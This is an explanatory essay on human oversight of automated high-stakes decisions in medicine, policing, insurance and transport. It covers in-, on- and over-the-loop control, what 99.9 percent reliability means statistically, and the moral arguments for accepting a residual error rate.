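# Human Judgement and Full Automation in High-Stakes Decisions

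## Degrees of human control over automated decisions

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions that people used to make, or to influence those they still make. Much of it is trivial, such as recommending biscuits in an online shop. But software now also helps decide who gets a drug, whom the police arrest, what an insurer pays and when a car brakes.

Two questions recur in the argument about handing high-stakes decisions to machines. The first is whether a system that works as intended and is right 99.9 percent of the time can still produce outcomes that nobody can justify. The second is whether an accountable human, deciding alone or checking a machine, does better than the machine would by itself.

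The answers may well differ between kinds of work, and these four fields cover a fair range. In medicine, software analyses scans and suggests diagnoses, and a wrong decision can mean an untreated cancer or a harmful drug. In policing, it matches faces to photographs and scores people's risk of offending, so a mistake can put an innocent person in a cell or leave a dangerous one free. Insurers and their actuaries, who price risks, use it to set premiums and decide claims, and an error can leave a sick person without the money for treatment. In transport, it steers cars, flies aircraft and controls trains, and a wrong decision can kill within seconds, before anyone could appeal against it.

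### One prescription, four arrangements

A patient who takes a daily tablet for high blood pressure will run out next week and asks for a renewal. Before she gets it, a person or a program has to check that the drug still suits her, which means checking that her blood pressure readings look right, that no new medicine interacts badly with the drug, and that she has not reported a worrying side effect. Software can do much of this checking, and a clinic can give its staff more or less control over the result.

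With a *human in the loop*, no decision takes effect until a person has approved it. For example, software reads a patient's record and recommends renewing a prescription, but a doctor must agree before anything goes to the pharmacy. With a *human on the loop*, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The software sends out renewals, and a pharmacist monitors them and can stop one. A *human over the loop* sets the aims and reviews the overall results. A medical director, for instance, lists the drugs that the software may renew and the patients it must exclude, reads the monthly figures on refusals and complications, and changes the rules if the figures look bad. Under *full automation*, the machine's decision takes effect with no person reviewing the individual case beforehand. The US state of Utah has a pilot programme for prescription renewal by software.

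These arrangements can overlap. A fully automated service may well have a medical director overseeing it. And if the pharmacist is looking at another patient's renewal when this patient's goes through, "on the loop" control amounts to full automation for this patient.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a sharper way to tell "in the loop" from "on the loop", which is to ask whether the process would still produce a decision without the person. If it wouldn't, the person is in the loop, and the paper compares them to a gate. If it would, but the person could have prevented or changed the result, they are on the loop, and the paper compares them to a switch. Older classifications tend to blur this distinction. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) ranks automation on a scale of increasing machine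 authority. At one level the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at the next it gives the human a limited time to object. Baum and Laux see a difference in kind between these adjacent levels, and the prescription example supports their view. If the doctor goes home early or isn't paying attention, a patient who needs her approval has to wait for the tablets, while a patient whose renewal she could only have vetoed gets them on time, whether or not they are safe.

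Human control depends less on how long the review takes than on whether it happens before the decision takes effect. A doctor who approves the whole day's prescription renewals at six o'clock, before any reaches the pharmacy, still controls each one, while a doctor who reads the log the next morning can only affect later patients.

Usage varies a good deal between sources. PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, guidance for companies from Singapore's data protection regulator, treats "over the loop" and "on the loop" as the same thing. Baum and Laux also count periodic review of logs and setting limits in advance as "on the loop". DPEX Network's *‘Human-in-the-Loop’ Is Not a Magic Wand* reserves "over the loop" for governance of the whole system. That seems more useful, because watching one renewal and reviewing ten thousand require different skills. Kandikatla and Radeljić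 (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, use another term, "human in command", for ultimate authority over a system's objectives. However, their clinical example is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects the software's predictions of safety risks in a drug trial, which looks a lot like a human in the loop.

One person can have different degrees of control over different decisions. A clinic might require a doctor's approval for any change of dose, let her veto renewals at the old dose, and have her help write the list of drugs that the software may handle. Whether there is a human in the loop therefore depends on the decision in question.

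The usual advice is to choose the degree of human control according to the risk. The PDPC suggests weighing the likelihood of harm against its severity, and adds that organisations may consider whether the harm is reversible and whether human involvement is practicable. One of its examples is Grab, a ride-hailing company that matches drivers to passengers more than 5,000 times a minute. No person could review that many matches, and a poor match does little harm, so Grab fully automates the matching. In a checklist on human intervention, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, similarly asks for oversight in proportion to the risk, with more formal and fail-safe processes where the risk to people's rights is high. This advice is sensible, but it is less helpful where the stakes are high and decisions are also numerous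 or fast, as in much of medicine and nearly all of transport.

### What the machine does before anyone decides

Parasuraman and colleagues separated four functions in a decision, each of which can be automated to a different degree: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. For the prescription, a clinic's software might collect blood pressure readings and pharmacy records, estimate from them the risk of continuing the drug, recommend renewal or refusal, and send the order. A doctor who examines the patient, decides for herself and lets the software send the order has automated only the last function and given up very little control.

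The opposite case is harder to classify. Suppose a doctor must approve every prescription renewal, but software gathers and analyses all the information. Her screen shows one line, "Readings stable, no clashes, renew." But the software used only one hospital's records, and last month the patient collected a new medicine from a different hospital. The doctor approves. By the gate test this was a human decision, since nothing would have happened without her, but nothing on the screen could have led her to refuse, so the software's selection of what she saw had more or less decided the outcome.

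For such cases, Baum and Laux ask whether the person could have reached the same judgement by independent means. A doctor who opens the full record or rings the patient could. The answer is less certain after long use of a system. They describe an intensive-care clinician whose whole sense of which patients are in danger has come to follow a warning system's predictions. The clinician can still override the system, but does so with ideas that partly came from it, so this check is less independent than it looks.

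Automating the early functions can also determine which cases a person sees. A clinic might have its software approve routine renewal requests and pass unusual ones to a doctor. This works only if the software can recognise the unusual ones. Fox Rothschild's *12 Myths About Automated Decision Making Systems Per the EDPS* (2025), a law firm's digest of guidance from the European Data Protection Supervisor, lists reliable handover from software to people among the myths, because most systems cannot accurately assess their own limits.

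For these reasons, some writers distrust the vocabulary itself. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of being "in the loop". In engineering, a control loop carries instructions back to the machine, but in everyday speech, someone kept in the loop is only kept informed and is not expected to act. Companies and officials can exploit this confusion to make a person who receives information sound like a person in control, which the paper calls "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. It recommends using the loop metaphor much more sparingly. The gate and the switch give the metaphor a definite meaning, which answers part of this complaint. But a gate does not ensure that anyone exercises judgement, and Baum and Laux themselves accept that somebody who clicks "approve" on every case without thinking is in the loop and oversees nothing. Even a conscientious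 person can end up doing this. A commentary on Singapore Law Watch gives the example of an AI office assistant that may spend $20 on stationery without asking but must consult a person before spending $20,000, and warns that someone who receives hundreds of requests a day will eventually approve them all by reflex.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out the conditions that make the overseer's position worth having. The relevant signs have to be available to the overseer, who has to notice them and read them correctly. The overseer also needs the skill and authority to act, and some action has to be feasible in the time left. The approving doctor in the example fails the first condition, and a pharmacist who spots a bad renewal after the courier has left fails the last.

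### Errors, bias and who answers for them

A *false alarm* flags something that is not there, and a *miss* fails to flag something that is. A smoke alarm gives a false alarm when it sounds for burnt toast, and a miss when it stays silent during a fire. Making the alarm more sensitive usually reduces misses but increases false alarms. The right balance depends on how much harm each error does, and setting it is a typical choice for a person over the loop. Suade Labs, a firm described in the PDPC's guidance, sells regulatory software to banks. It normally tunes its model to favour false alarms over misses, but found that some of its users preferred the opposite.

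Human overseers also make both errors. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, in which the overseer gathers cues until there seems to be enough evidence to step in. *Overriding* a machine means replacing its decision with another. Overriding a correct renewal is a false alarm, and letting a dangerous one through is a miss.

The *base rate* is the share of examined cases in which the target is present. When the target is rare, even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. For example, a kitchen smoke alarm goes off over toast far more often than over a fire, but it may still work well, because people make toast every day and most kitchens never catch fire.

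*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or the evidence should have led to a different answer. Examples include a driver who follows the satnav past a "road closed" sign and a doctor who renews a drug on the software's advice although the patient has just told her that it makes him faint. How strong the tendency is in practice, and whether training or better design reduces it, are empirical questions.

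*Accountability* is the duty to explain a decision, bear its consequences and repair any harm it caused. If a plumber floods a kitchen, the owner expects an explanation, payment for the damage and a working pipe. The plumber's employer may owe all three, so the person accountable for a mistake is not always the person who made it.

### Three reasons to keep a person in the process

People who call for human involvement tend to want several things at once. They may want somebody to catch the machine's errors, answer for the result, or treat the affected person with respect. Wilson and colleagues cite a similar division by Eggert, who sorts the problems with "meaningful human control" of weapons into compliance, dignity and responsibility, and they find all three in healthcare, finance, cars and aviation too. An arrangement can meet one of these aims and fail to meet the others, so each needs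 its own test.

Whether a person catches a machine's errors can be measured by comparing the machine alone, the person alone and the two together on the same cases. The comparison should count both the wrong decisions the person corrects and the correct ones the person makes wrong. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of ambition for human oversight. The least demanding is that the human can take over when the system fails, the next is that the human spots its bad outputs, and the most demanding is that the pair outperforms either one working alone. A pharmacist might be able to take over during a computer breakdown but add nothing when the system is working normally.

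Accountability has to be checked differently. The clinic should be able to name, before anything goes wrong, who will explain a harmful renewal and make amends for it, and that person should have the information, time and authority to decide otherwise. Gaube and colleagues warn of structures that give people the responsibility for preventing harm without the means to prevent it. A doctor whose name is on the form but who has ten seconds per case is in roughly that position. Accountability does not, on its face, require a human in the loop. The company that runs a fully automated service could accept the duty to explain and compensate, and a patient might be better off with that than with a claim against an overworked doctor.

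Respect is harder to test, but not impossible. If software refuses to renew a patient's painkillers because her record resembles those of people who misuse them, she may feel that somebody owed her a hearing, even if the refusal is correct. The test is whether she got reasons she could follow and could put her side to a person who was able to understand it and had the power to change the outcome. A receptionist who kindly reads the refusal off a screen does not meet this test, and neither does a doctor who approved the refusal without paying attention to her case.

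The tests can also conflict. A monthly audit by a medical director may catch many errors without any patient speaking to anyone. An appeal to a sympathetic doctor gives patients a hearing, but the doctor may approve some renewals that the software was right to refuse. If so, somebody has to decide how many extra errors to accept in exchange for a hearing, and measuring accuracy cannot settle that question.

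## What 99.9 percent reliability means in practice

*Reliability* is the share of decisions that are correct, and it can be measured by case, step, mile or hour. Because 99.9 percent is excellent in some of these units and disastrous in others, people need to know the unit before deciding how many errors to accept.

### Errors per action, per day and per mile

In the JAMA article *Error in Medicine*, Leape (1994) discussed a study of an intensive-care unit where each patient received an average of 178 "activities" a day. The staff made 1.7 errors per patient per day, so they got about 99 percent of the activities right. However, 29 percent of the errors could have caused serious or fatal injury, or about one such error per patient every two days. Leape added that industry would not tolerate a 1 percent failure rate, particularly in hazardous fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

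He then quoted W. E. Deming, an American statistician known for his work on quality control, who thought that even 99.9 percent might not be good enough. At that level, Deming wrote, O'Hare airport in Chicago would have two unsafe landings a day, the post would lose 16,000 items an hour, and banks would deduct 32,000 cheques an hour from the wrong accounts. These figures are illustrations rather than measurements, and their size depends on volume. Two unsafe landings a day, for example, would require 2,000 landings. A failure rate that would be a nuisance in the post would be enough to close an airport.

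Suppose the intensive-care staff had performed 99.9 percent of activities correctly. The chance that a patient gets through a day's 178 activities without an error would then be 0.999¹⁷⁸, or about 84 percent. About 16 percent of patients would still experience at least one error each day, and about 59 percent would experience one during a five-day stay. At the 99 percent that Leape reported, 83 percent of patients would experience at least one error each day. To reduce that to one patient in a thousand, the staff could make only one error in about 178,000 activities.

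This calculation assumes that every activity carries the same risk of error, regardless of what happened before it. If errors cluster, for instance among patients with complicated drug charts, fewer patients experience an error, but those who do tend to experience several.

The same formula applies to software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993) give the chance of at least one failure in n inputs as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance of failure on each input. A digital flight-control system handles ten or more inputs a second, so at 99.9 percent reliability per input it would fail, on average, at least once every 100 seconds.

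According to Leape, most medical errors do no harm, because somebody intercepts them or the patient's body copes. *What is an error?* (2000), a review of the medical literature, found that writers had defined errors as failed processes, without any link to later harm. The 16 percent above is therefore the share of patients who experience an error, and the share who are harmed would be smaller. Injury rates can still be startling when applied to a more familiar risk, such as flying. In *Reducing errors in medicine*, Berwick and Leape (1999) imagined an airline captain telling passengers that they had a 97 percent chance of arriving without significant injury. Leape thought hospital injuries caused little alarm because they happen one at a time, in thousands of different places, and so never reach the newspapers as a plane crash does.

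A car that was only 99.9 percent reliable per mile would be intolerable. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the American research organisation RAND, gives the rates for US drivers as 190 reported crashes, 77 reported injuries and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A car that crashed once every thousand miles would crash 100,000 times per 100 million miles, more than 500 times the reported human rate. Someone who drove it 10,000 miles a year would crash ten times a year. Measured by deaths, US drivers as a group, including those who are drunk or tired, are 99.9999989 percent reliable per mile.

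The right unit for measuring reliability depends on how the system can do harm. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, suggest counting failures per demand for a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown, which operates only when something else goes wrong. For flight controls they suggest counting per flight rather than per hour, because dangerous failures are most likely at take-off and landing. A supplier has an incentive to pick a smaller unit because it makes the failure rate look lower. A program that transcribes doctors' dictation with 99.9 percent of words correct will average one wrong word in every two 500-word letters, and that word could be the dose.

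### Rare targets and false alarms

A bare "99.9 percent" also leaves out the base rate, which matters as much as the unit when the software is looking for something rare. Suppose it checks one million people, of whom 100 are true targets, such as people with an unusual disease or people on a police watchlist. It is right about 99.9 percent of the targets and 99.9 percent of everyone else. Rounded to whole people, the results are as follows.

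| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Everyone else | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | 1,100 | 998,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 100 of the 1,100 alerts, or about 9 percent, are right, even though nothing has malfunctioned. The software rarely flags people who are not targets, but there are 10,000 times as many of them as there are targets.

If the million people included 10,000 targets instead of 100, about 91 percent of the same software's alerts would be right. As a rule of thumb, if the software misses few targets and its false-alarm rate equals the base rate, about half of its alerts are right. In the original example, the software would have to classify 99.99 percent of non-targets correctly to reach that level.

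Overall accuracy is a poor guide when targets are rare. A program that never flagged anybody would be right about 99.99 percent of these people, more than the software in the example, but it would find no targets. A buyer needs to know the miss rate, the false-alarm rate and the base rate separately.

The software may still be worth having. It has narrowed a million people down to 1,100, and anyone it cleared has only about a one in ten million chance of being a target. Whether 1,000 false alarms are acceptable depends on what follows an alert. An arrest is a much greater imposition than a second blood test, which is why the proportion of false alerts matters so much when, for instance, the police in London scan the faces of passers-by.

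### How much evidence the claim needs

A run of successes is weaker evidence of reliability than people tend to think. If a system's true error rate is p, the chance that it handles n independent cases without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any error rate that would produce such a run less than 5 percent of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95 percent upper bound on the error rate of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is known as the "rule of three". To claim 99.9 percent reliability, which means at most one error in 1,000, a supplier therefore needs about 3,000 cases without an error.

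Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of this rule when some were reporting no deaths, or even no complications, from keyhole operations. After 100 operations without complications, a surgeon can rule out only complication rates above about 3 percent. Even fairly large studies can be too small to establish 99.9 percent reliability. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, calculated that even if none of its 1,250 patients had liver trouble, the true rate could be as high as 2.4 per 1,000.

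A system that is right 99.9 percent of the time will usually fail this test. It will make three errors in 3,000 cases on average, and has only a 5 percent chance of making none. To have a 90 percent chance of making no errors, a system would have to average just one error in about 28,000 cases. Testers can allow for an error or two if they use more cases. With one error, they need about 4,700 cases to support the same claim.

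Reliability is harder to test when targets are rare. To show that software misses at most one target in 1,000, testers need 3,000 targets. In the example above, where one person in 10,000 is a target, they would have to check 30 million people to find that many. They could instead put together a test set with extra targets, but it would be less like ordinary use.

All this assumes that the cases counted as successes were in fact successes. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of treatments, advises readers to check how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm and how long they followed the patients. If a program misses a small tumour, the scan may count as a success until the patient falls ill two years later.

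### The evidence for cars and aircraft

Kalra and Paddock used the same reasoning to work out how far driverless cars would have to travel without killing anyone to show that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Dividing three by the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. At 50 percent confidence, which carmakers sometimes accept for components, the required distance would fall to about 64 million miles.

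Those figures assume no deaths. If deaths do occur, estimating their rate to within 20 percent requires enough driving for about 96 of them. At the human rate, that is 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same 100 cars. Safer cars would take even longer to assess because they would have fewer deaths to count. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety in terms of deaths and injuries before the cars went on sale. Crashes and injuries are more common than deaths, so a few million miles without any could provide some evidence about their rates. Driverless taxis have since produced much more crash data than the test fleets of 2016.

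Civil aviation has a stricter target. A critical system on a passenger aircraft should have fewer than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ (a billion) flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini show that this target is reasonable. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over a 30-year lifetime, and each aircraft is likely to have many critical systems.

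By the rule of three, proving a failure rate below one per billion hours from failure-free operation alone would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years for a single copy of the system. Butler and Finelli considered a requirement ten times as strict, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, and calculated that even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear. They add that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

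Before testing a new system, engineers already know how similar systems have performed and how carefully this one was built. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should include this knowledge in the calculation, and that cautious bounds can lead to worse decisions. For example, a hospital might reject a new test that made no errors in 300 cases, because the upper bound on its error rate is 1 percent, and keep an old one with a known error rate of 0.5 percent, even though the new one is probably better.

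This criticism is fair, but prior knowledge isn't enough on its own. Littlewood and Strigini themselves prefer a method that combines prior belief with test results. They find that, for an observer with no prior knowledge, a system that has run for a given time without failure has an even chance of running that long again without failure. An observer who wants a median of a million hours to the next failure, but will test for only a thousand, must more or less believe in the million hours from the start. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that anyone's record of building software justifies such a strong belief.

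Operating experience can supply the missing evidence, but only after a system is in use. The Bell telephone network's switches reportedly met a requirement of no more than three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisited the problem two decades on. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but the tests themselves were now in doubt, including whether they could reliably distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Littlewood and Strigini denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, was somewhat more optimistic and argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

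Littlewood and Strigini see three honest options when nobody can show that a system meets its reliability target. Its owners can leave it unused, use it with limited confidence, or set a looser target at first and openly defend that as a decision about acceptable risk. Littlewood and Strigini object to demanding a tiny failure rate and then accepting good development methods as proof that the system achieves it.

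### What an average hides

Even a well-supported average does not show where the errors fall. Software that decides correctly for 99.9 percent of 100,000 patients makes 100 errors. If all of these fall on the 1,000 patients with a particular rare condition, one in ten of those patients gets a wrong decision.

Testers can look for this by applying the rule of three to each group separately, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes for age and gender groups in drug trials. If only 150 of 3,000 clean cases come from people over 80, the upper bound on the error rate for that group is 2 percent, twenty times the overall bound. Supporting a claim of 99.9 percent reliability for every group would take about 3,000 clean cases from each.

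Errors can also fall repeatedly on one person. If false alarms occur at random in one scan out of a thousand, a commuter who passes a face scanner twice a day on 225 working days a year has a 36 percent chance of at least one false alarm in that year. But if she looks like somebody on the watchlist, she may set it off almost every morning, while thousands of other commuters never do.

A different problem arises when many places rely on the same software. Engineers have long hoped to make software safer by having separate teams each write a version and using the majority output. Butler and Finelli give an example in which three versions run once a second and each fails on one input in a million. If the versions fail independently, the chance that the system fails in any given hour is about one in 100 million. Without that assumption, it could be as high as one in 100.

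Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson that contradicted the assumption of independence. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of 0.07 percent of the inputs, which made them slightly more than 99.9 percent reliable. If the failures had been independent, two typical versions would have failed together on about one input in two million, but failures coincided much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini attribute part of this to some inputs being harder than others. When one version fails on an input, that input is more likely to be a hard one, so the next version is more likely to fail on it too.

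Copies of one program are even less independent than separately written versions, since they will usually make the same mistake on the same input. If 500 hospitals use the same software to read scans, a patient whose tumour the software misses at one hospital may get the same wrong result at another, where a different doctor might have found the tumour. Errors can also bunch in time. A service that decides 10,000 cases a day could get more than a third of them wrong on the day after a bad update and still report 99.9 percent reliability for the year, if it made no other mistakes.

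One advantage of shared errors is that engineers who find the fault can correct every copy at once, whereas nobody can retrain the doctors of 500 hospitals overnight. Doctors' errors are not independent either. Doctors learn from similar textbooks, and Leape describes habits of thought that lead people astray in similar ways, such as looking for evidence that supports their first idea and ignoring the rest. So the difference between people and software here is one of degree. Multiplying a doctor's miss rate by a program's is also a bad way to predict how often both will miss a tumour, because a faint one may be hard for both to detect.

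Conditions in use may differ from those in the test. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability figure applies to a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to convert it for another. They cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Testers are unlikely to find such faults, but with a new type of scanner or an unfamiliar mix of patients, the input that triggers one could become common.

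The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a report on how to develop dependable software, calls for explicit claims about dependability because no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions. For the prescription software, such a claim might be that 99.9 percent of renewals are correct, counted per prescription, for adults who take one of the listed blood pressure drugs and whose full records are available to the software. The claim should also name the version tested, since a repair can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that the only way to be confident in a changed program is to run it for a long time without seeing a failure from the change. Strictly speaking, a clinic whose supplier updates the software every month would need another 3,000 cases without a failure each month.

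## When a remaining error rate can be justified

Suppose a supplier has done all this testing and its software decides 99.9 percent of cases correctly. The remaining mistakes are its *residual error*, meaning the errors a decision process still makes when it and all its checks work as intended. Better maintenance won't remove them, so somebody has to decide whether they are acceptable.

### The argument from known victims

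The simplest case against using such a system runs as follows.

1. The system will wrongly kill or ruin some people.
2. Its operators know this in advance.
3. Nobody may knowingly run a process that will wrongly kill or ruin people.
4. Therefore nobody may use the system.

Any system that makes enough serious decisions will make some harmful errors, even if it is 99.9 percent reliable.

The software's operators know that somebody will suffer from its errors, but usually not who. They are normally in the same position as a surgeon who knows that one in a thousand of her patients dies on the table. She may carry on operating, and her patients are generally glad that she does, but she must not operate when she knows that the patient in front of her will die as a result.

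A ban on knowingly running such a process ignores this difference, and it would rule out much more than the software. The managers of every large hospital staffed by people know that it will kill some patients by mistake, and the officials who open a new road know that some people will die on it. The ban would even rule out the electricity supply. Britain's Health and Safety Executive explained how it decides which risks to allow in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It puts the risk of being killed by electricity at about one in a million per person per year, and adds that electricity saves many more lives than it takes, for example through heating and life-support machines.

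To apply the ban only to machines, a defender of the argument would need a reason why a wrong decision by software is worse for the person it kills than the same decision by a tired doctor, and the premises don't include one. A better option is to weaken the ban, so that nobody may knowingly run a process that will wrongly kill or ruin people unless they can justify it to those people. Those who run hospitals and roads can often do this. Whether those who run a particular machine can do so depends on what counts as a justification.

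### The comparative reply and the changed victim

People usually justify a remaining error rate by comparing it with those of the alternatives. Someone or something has to decide these cases, and every available process makes mistakes, so people should use the one that makes the fewest.

This reply seems less convincing when automation changes who dies. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, and its doctors would lose three through error: Alice, Ben and Carla. A machine would save those three but lose David, whom the doctors would have saved. The other 996 would survive either way.

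The comparison favours the machine, with one death to the doctors' three. David's family can truthfully say that he would be alive if the hospital had kept its doctors, but if it does keep them, Alice's family can truthfully say that the machine would have saved her. David's complaint seems special mainly because the doctors were there first. If the hospital had used the machine for twenty years and then brought in doctors, the people who died because of the change would be Alice, Ben and Carla. The existing arrangement may carry some weight if, for example, the hospital promised David a doctor, but it is hard to see why it should outweigh two extra deaths.

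Death rates alone do not show whether different patients are dying. If the machine had lost only Alice, the totals would still be three and one, but no patient would be worse off. To tell the two situations apart, the hospital has to run both processes on the same patients. Doing so could also save more of them. In the example, the doctors and the machine disagree about all four patients, so a reviewer who settled the disagreements correctly would save everybody.

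### Totals, prospects and complaints

Consequentialists, who judge a policy by its results, would choose the machine. They consider David's death and Alice's equally bad, and the machine prevents two deaths overall. They might change their minds if David were 20 and the others were 95, or if news of his death frightened patients away from the hospital. But this approach sets no limit on what can be traded against lives, so it could favour a machine that killed more patients than the doctors did if it saved a little time or money for enough other people.

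Contractualists object to this kind of adding up. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who developed the best-known version of their view, held that people should act on principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person objects to a principle on his or her own behalf, and contractualists compare these objections one by one instead of combining them. On this view, saving a million people a minute each could not outweigh one person's death.

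Contractualists disagree about when to assess people's objections to a risky policy. *Ex ante* contractualists consider everyone's prospects before anyone knows who will suffer. *Ex post* contractualists consider the outcomes the policy will foreseeably produce, and so count the complaints of those who die. Scanlon originally took the ex post view, while Frick (2015) defends the ex ante view in *Contractualism and social risk*.

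The machine is clearly better if we judge by each patient's prospects. Before treatment, nobody knows who the four patients are, and the machine cuts everyone's risk of a wrongful death, including David's, from three in 1,000 to one in 1,000. He would have had every reason to choose it. Frick defends this reasoning by treating a policy such as mass vaccination as a set of individual gambles. If a doctor could justify the gamble to each child for that child's own sake, on this view she can justify vaccinating all of them, even though she knows that some child will probably die.

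The result is closer if we judge by outcomes. David loses his life under the machine and Alice loses hers under the doctors, so their complaints are equally strong. Scanlon allowed the number of people affected to break such a tie, which again favours the machine. The case of the changed victim, in its basic form, therefore does not defeat the comparative reply.

Small changes to the case can make the theories imply different choices. Suppose the hospital learns that the software always fails on patients with David's rare enzyme disorder, but it must use one process for everybody. The only change is that the hospital now knows who would die under the software. David faces certain death under the software, while each of the other patients faces only a 0.3 percent risk under the doctors. If the strongest individual claim decides the matter, as ex ante contractualists think, the hospital must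 keep its doctors and let three people die instead of one.

Software complicates this further. A program that always gives the same answer to the same record would have failed David whether or not anybody knew it, so his "one in 1,000" risk reflected the hospital's ignorance more than real chance. Some contractualists therefore give full weight to the complaint of a person whose fate is already settled, even if nobody can yet identify them. On that view, David might have a stronger complaint than Alice if her death depended on which doctor happened to be on duty.

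The theories also diverge when the machine's advantage is speed or cost. Suppose four in 1,000 patients die with the machine and three with the doctors, but the machine sees everyone an hour sooner. On the ex post view, no individual's saved hour can outweigh the extra death. On the ex ante view, the choice depends on whether each patient would accept an additional one in 1,000 risk of dying to save an hour. Hardly anyone would, but most people probably would accept a risk of one in ten million, since they take larger risks to drive to a cheaper supermarket.

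James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, describes a dilemma for contractualists. If they consider actual outcomes, they struggle to justify the risks in most public policy. If they consider only expected outcomes, it is unclear how their advice differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Rüger, in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, thinks the ex ante view has consequences few contractualists could accept, and recommends the ex post view instead.

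This dispute seldom affects whether a remaining error rate is justified when a machine's main benefit is fewer deaths or fewer wrongful arrests, but it matters a good deal when buyers want the machine because it is cheaper.

### Why a lower total may not be enough

Even if a machine makes fewer mistakes than people do, some of its mistakes may be impossible to justify. The clearest example is an error that someone could easily have prevented. Suppose a patient died because the software could not read records from a second hospital, and a programmer could have fixed this in a week. Telling his family that the doctors would have lost three patients does not justify his death. They can accept that the machine is better than the doctors and still ask why the hospital did not use a better machine. A fair assessment therefore compares the machine with the best version that was reasonably available.

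Errors that all fall on one group raise a different problem. The software described earlier made all 100 of its errors on 1,000 patients with a rare condition. If those errors were fatal, and doctors would have lost 300 patients spread evenly across the same 100,000, the software would cut total deaths by two-thirds. But it would raise the risk of death for people with the condition from 0.3 percent to 10 percent. They would have a strong complaint, even before anyone died, that they had been put at greater risk so that everyone else could be safer.

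HSE gives a real example in which the errors were avoidable and unevenly spread. In the late 1990s the average yearly risk that gas would kill a member of the British public was only about one in 1.5 million. But some people died because their landlords had skipped simple safety checks, and these tenants were often young. HSE responded with enforcement and publicity, and commented that concerns like these in effect override the averages.

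It also matters whether the people at risk share in the benefit. A patient who lets software choose her treatment runs the risk for the sake of her own health. A man whose face resembles that of a wanted burglar may get very little from the police scanner that stops him, and he never chose to use it. Frick's method of splitting a policy into individual gambles works less well here, because the gamble is good for some people and bad for others. In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Endörfer argues that ex ante contractualism cannot explain why victims of routine activities of this sort should receive compensation. On that theory, if the risk was acceptable to everyone beforehand, the later injury gives the victim no new complaint. That seems a serious weakness in a theory meant to cover high-stakes errors, since most people would think the man stopped by mistake deserved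 an apology and some money.

People are often most disturbed by an error that no competent person would have made, such as a car driving into the side of a white lorry in broad daylight. Such a crash is no worse for the person killed than an ordinary one. It matters morally mainly as evidence, because if any competent driver would have seen the lorry, there was probably some affordable way for the car to detect it too. Odd errors are also harder for other people to guard against, since pedestrians can recognise a distracted driver but don't know what confuses a camera. But Alice, Ben and Carla would die of errors that a competent machine would not have made, and as machines improve, people may come to find such deaths equally strange.

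Finally, some errors can be corrected. An insurer can pay a wrongly refused claim with interest, and the police can release a man they should not have arrested, although he will still have spent a night in a cell. Other errors, such as the one in David's case, cannot be corrected. A 0.1 percent error rate is therefore easier to defend where people can discover and contest a mistake in time. If they get no reasons for a decision, they may never discover the mistake, and it will also be missing from the supplier's statistics.

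### Blackstone's ratio

The examples so far have treated all wrong decisions as equal, but false alarms and misses are often not equally bad. The most famous statement of this is from the English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote in 1769: "it is better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". Others have used different numbers. O'Toole (2015), in *Investigate quote?*, a message to a mailing list about language, reproduces a passage from around 1470 in which the judge John Fortescue preferred that twenty guilty men escape death. *n Guilty Men*, an article about the ratio, begins with Abraham bargaining with God over Sodom, until God agrees to spare the city for the sake of ten righteous people.

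Reading the ratio as a weight gives a rule for deciding cases. Let p be the probability that a defendant is guilty, and count a wrongful conviction as ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. The expected harm is then 10(1 − p) for a conviction and p for an acquittal. The court should convict only if p is greater than 10(1 − p), so p must exceed 10/11, or about 91 percent. Fortescue's ratio of twenty to one would raise the threshold to about 95 percent.

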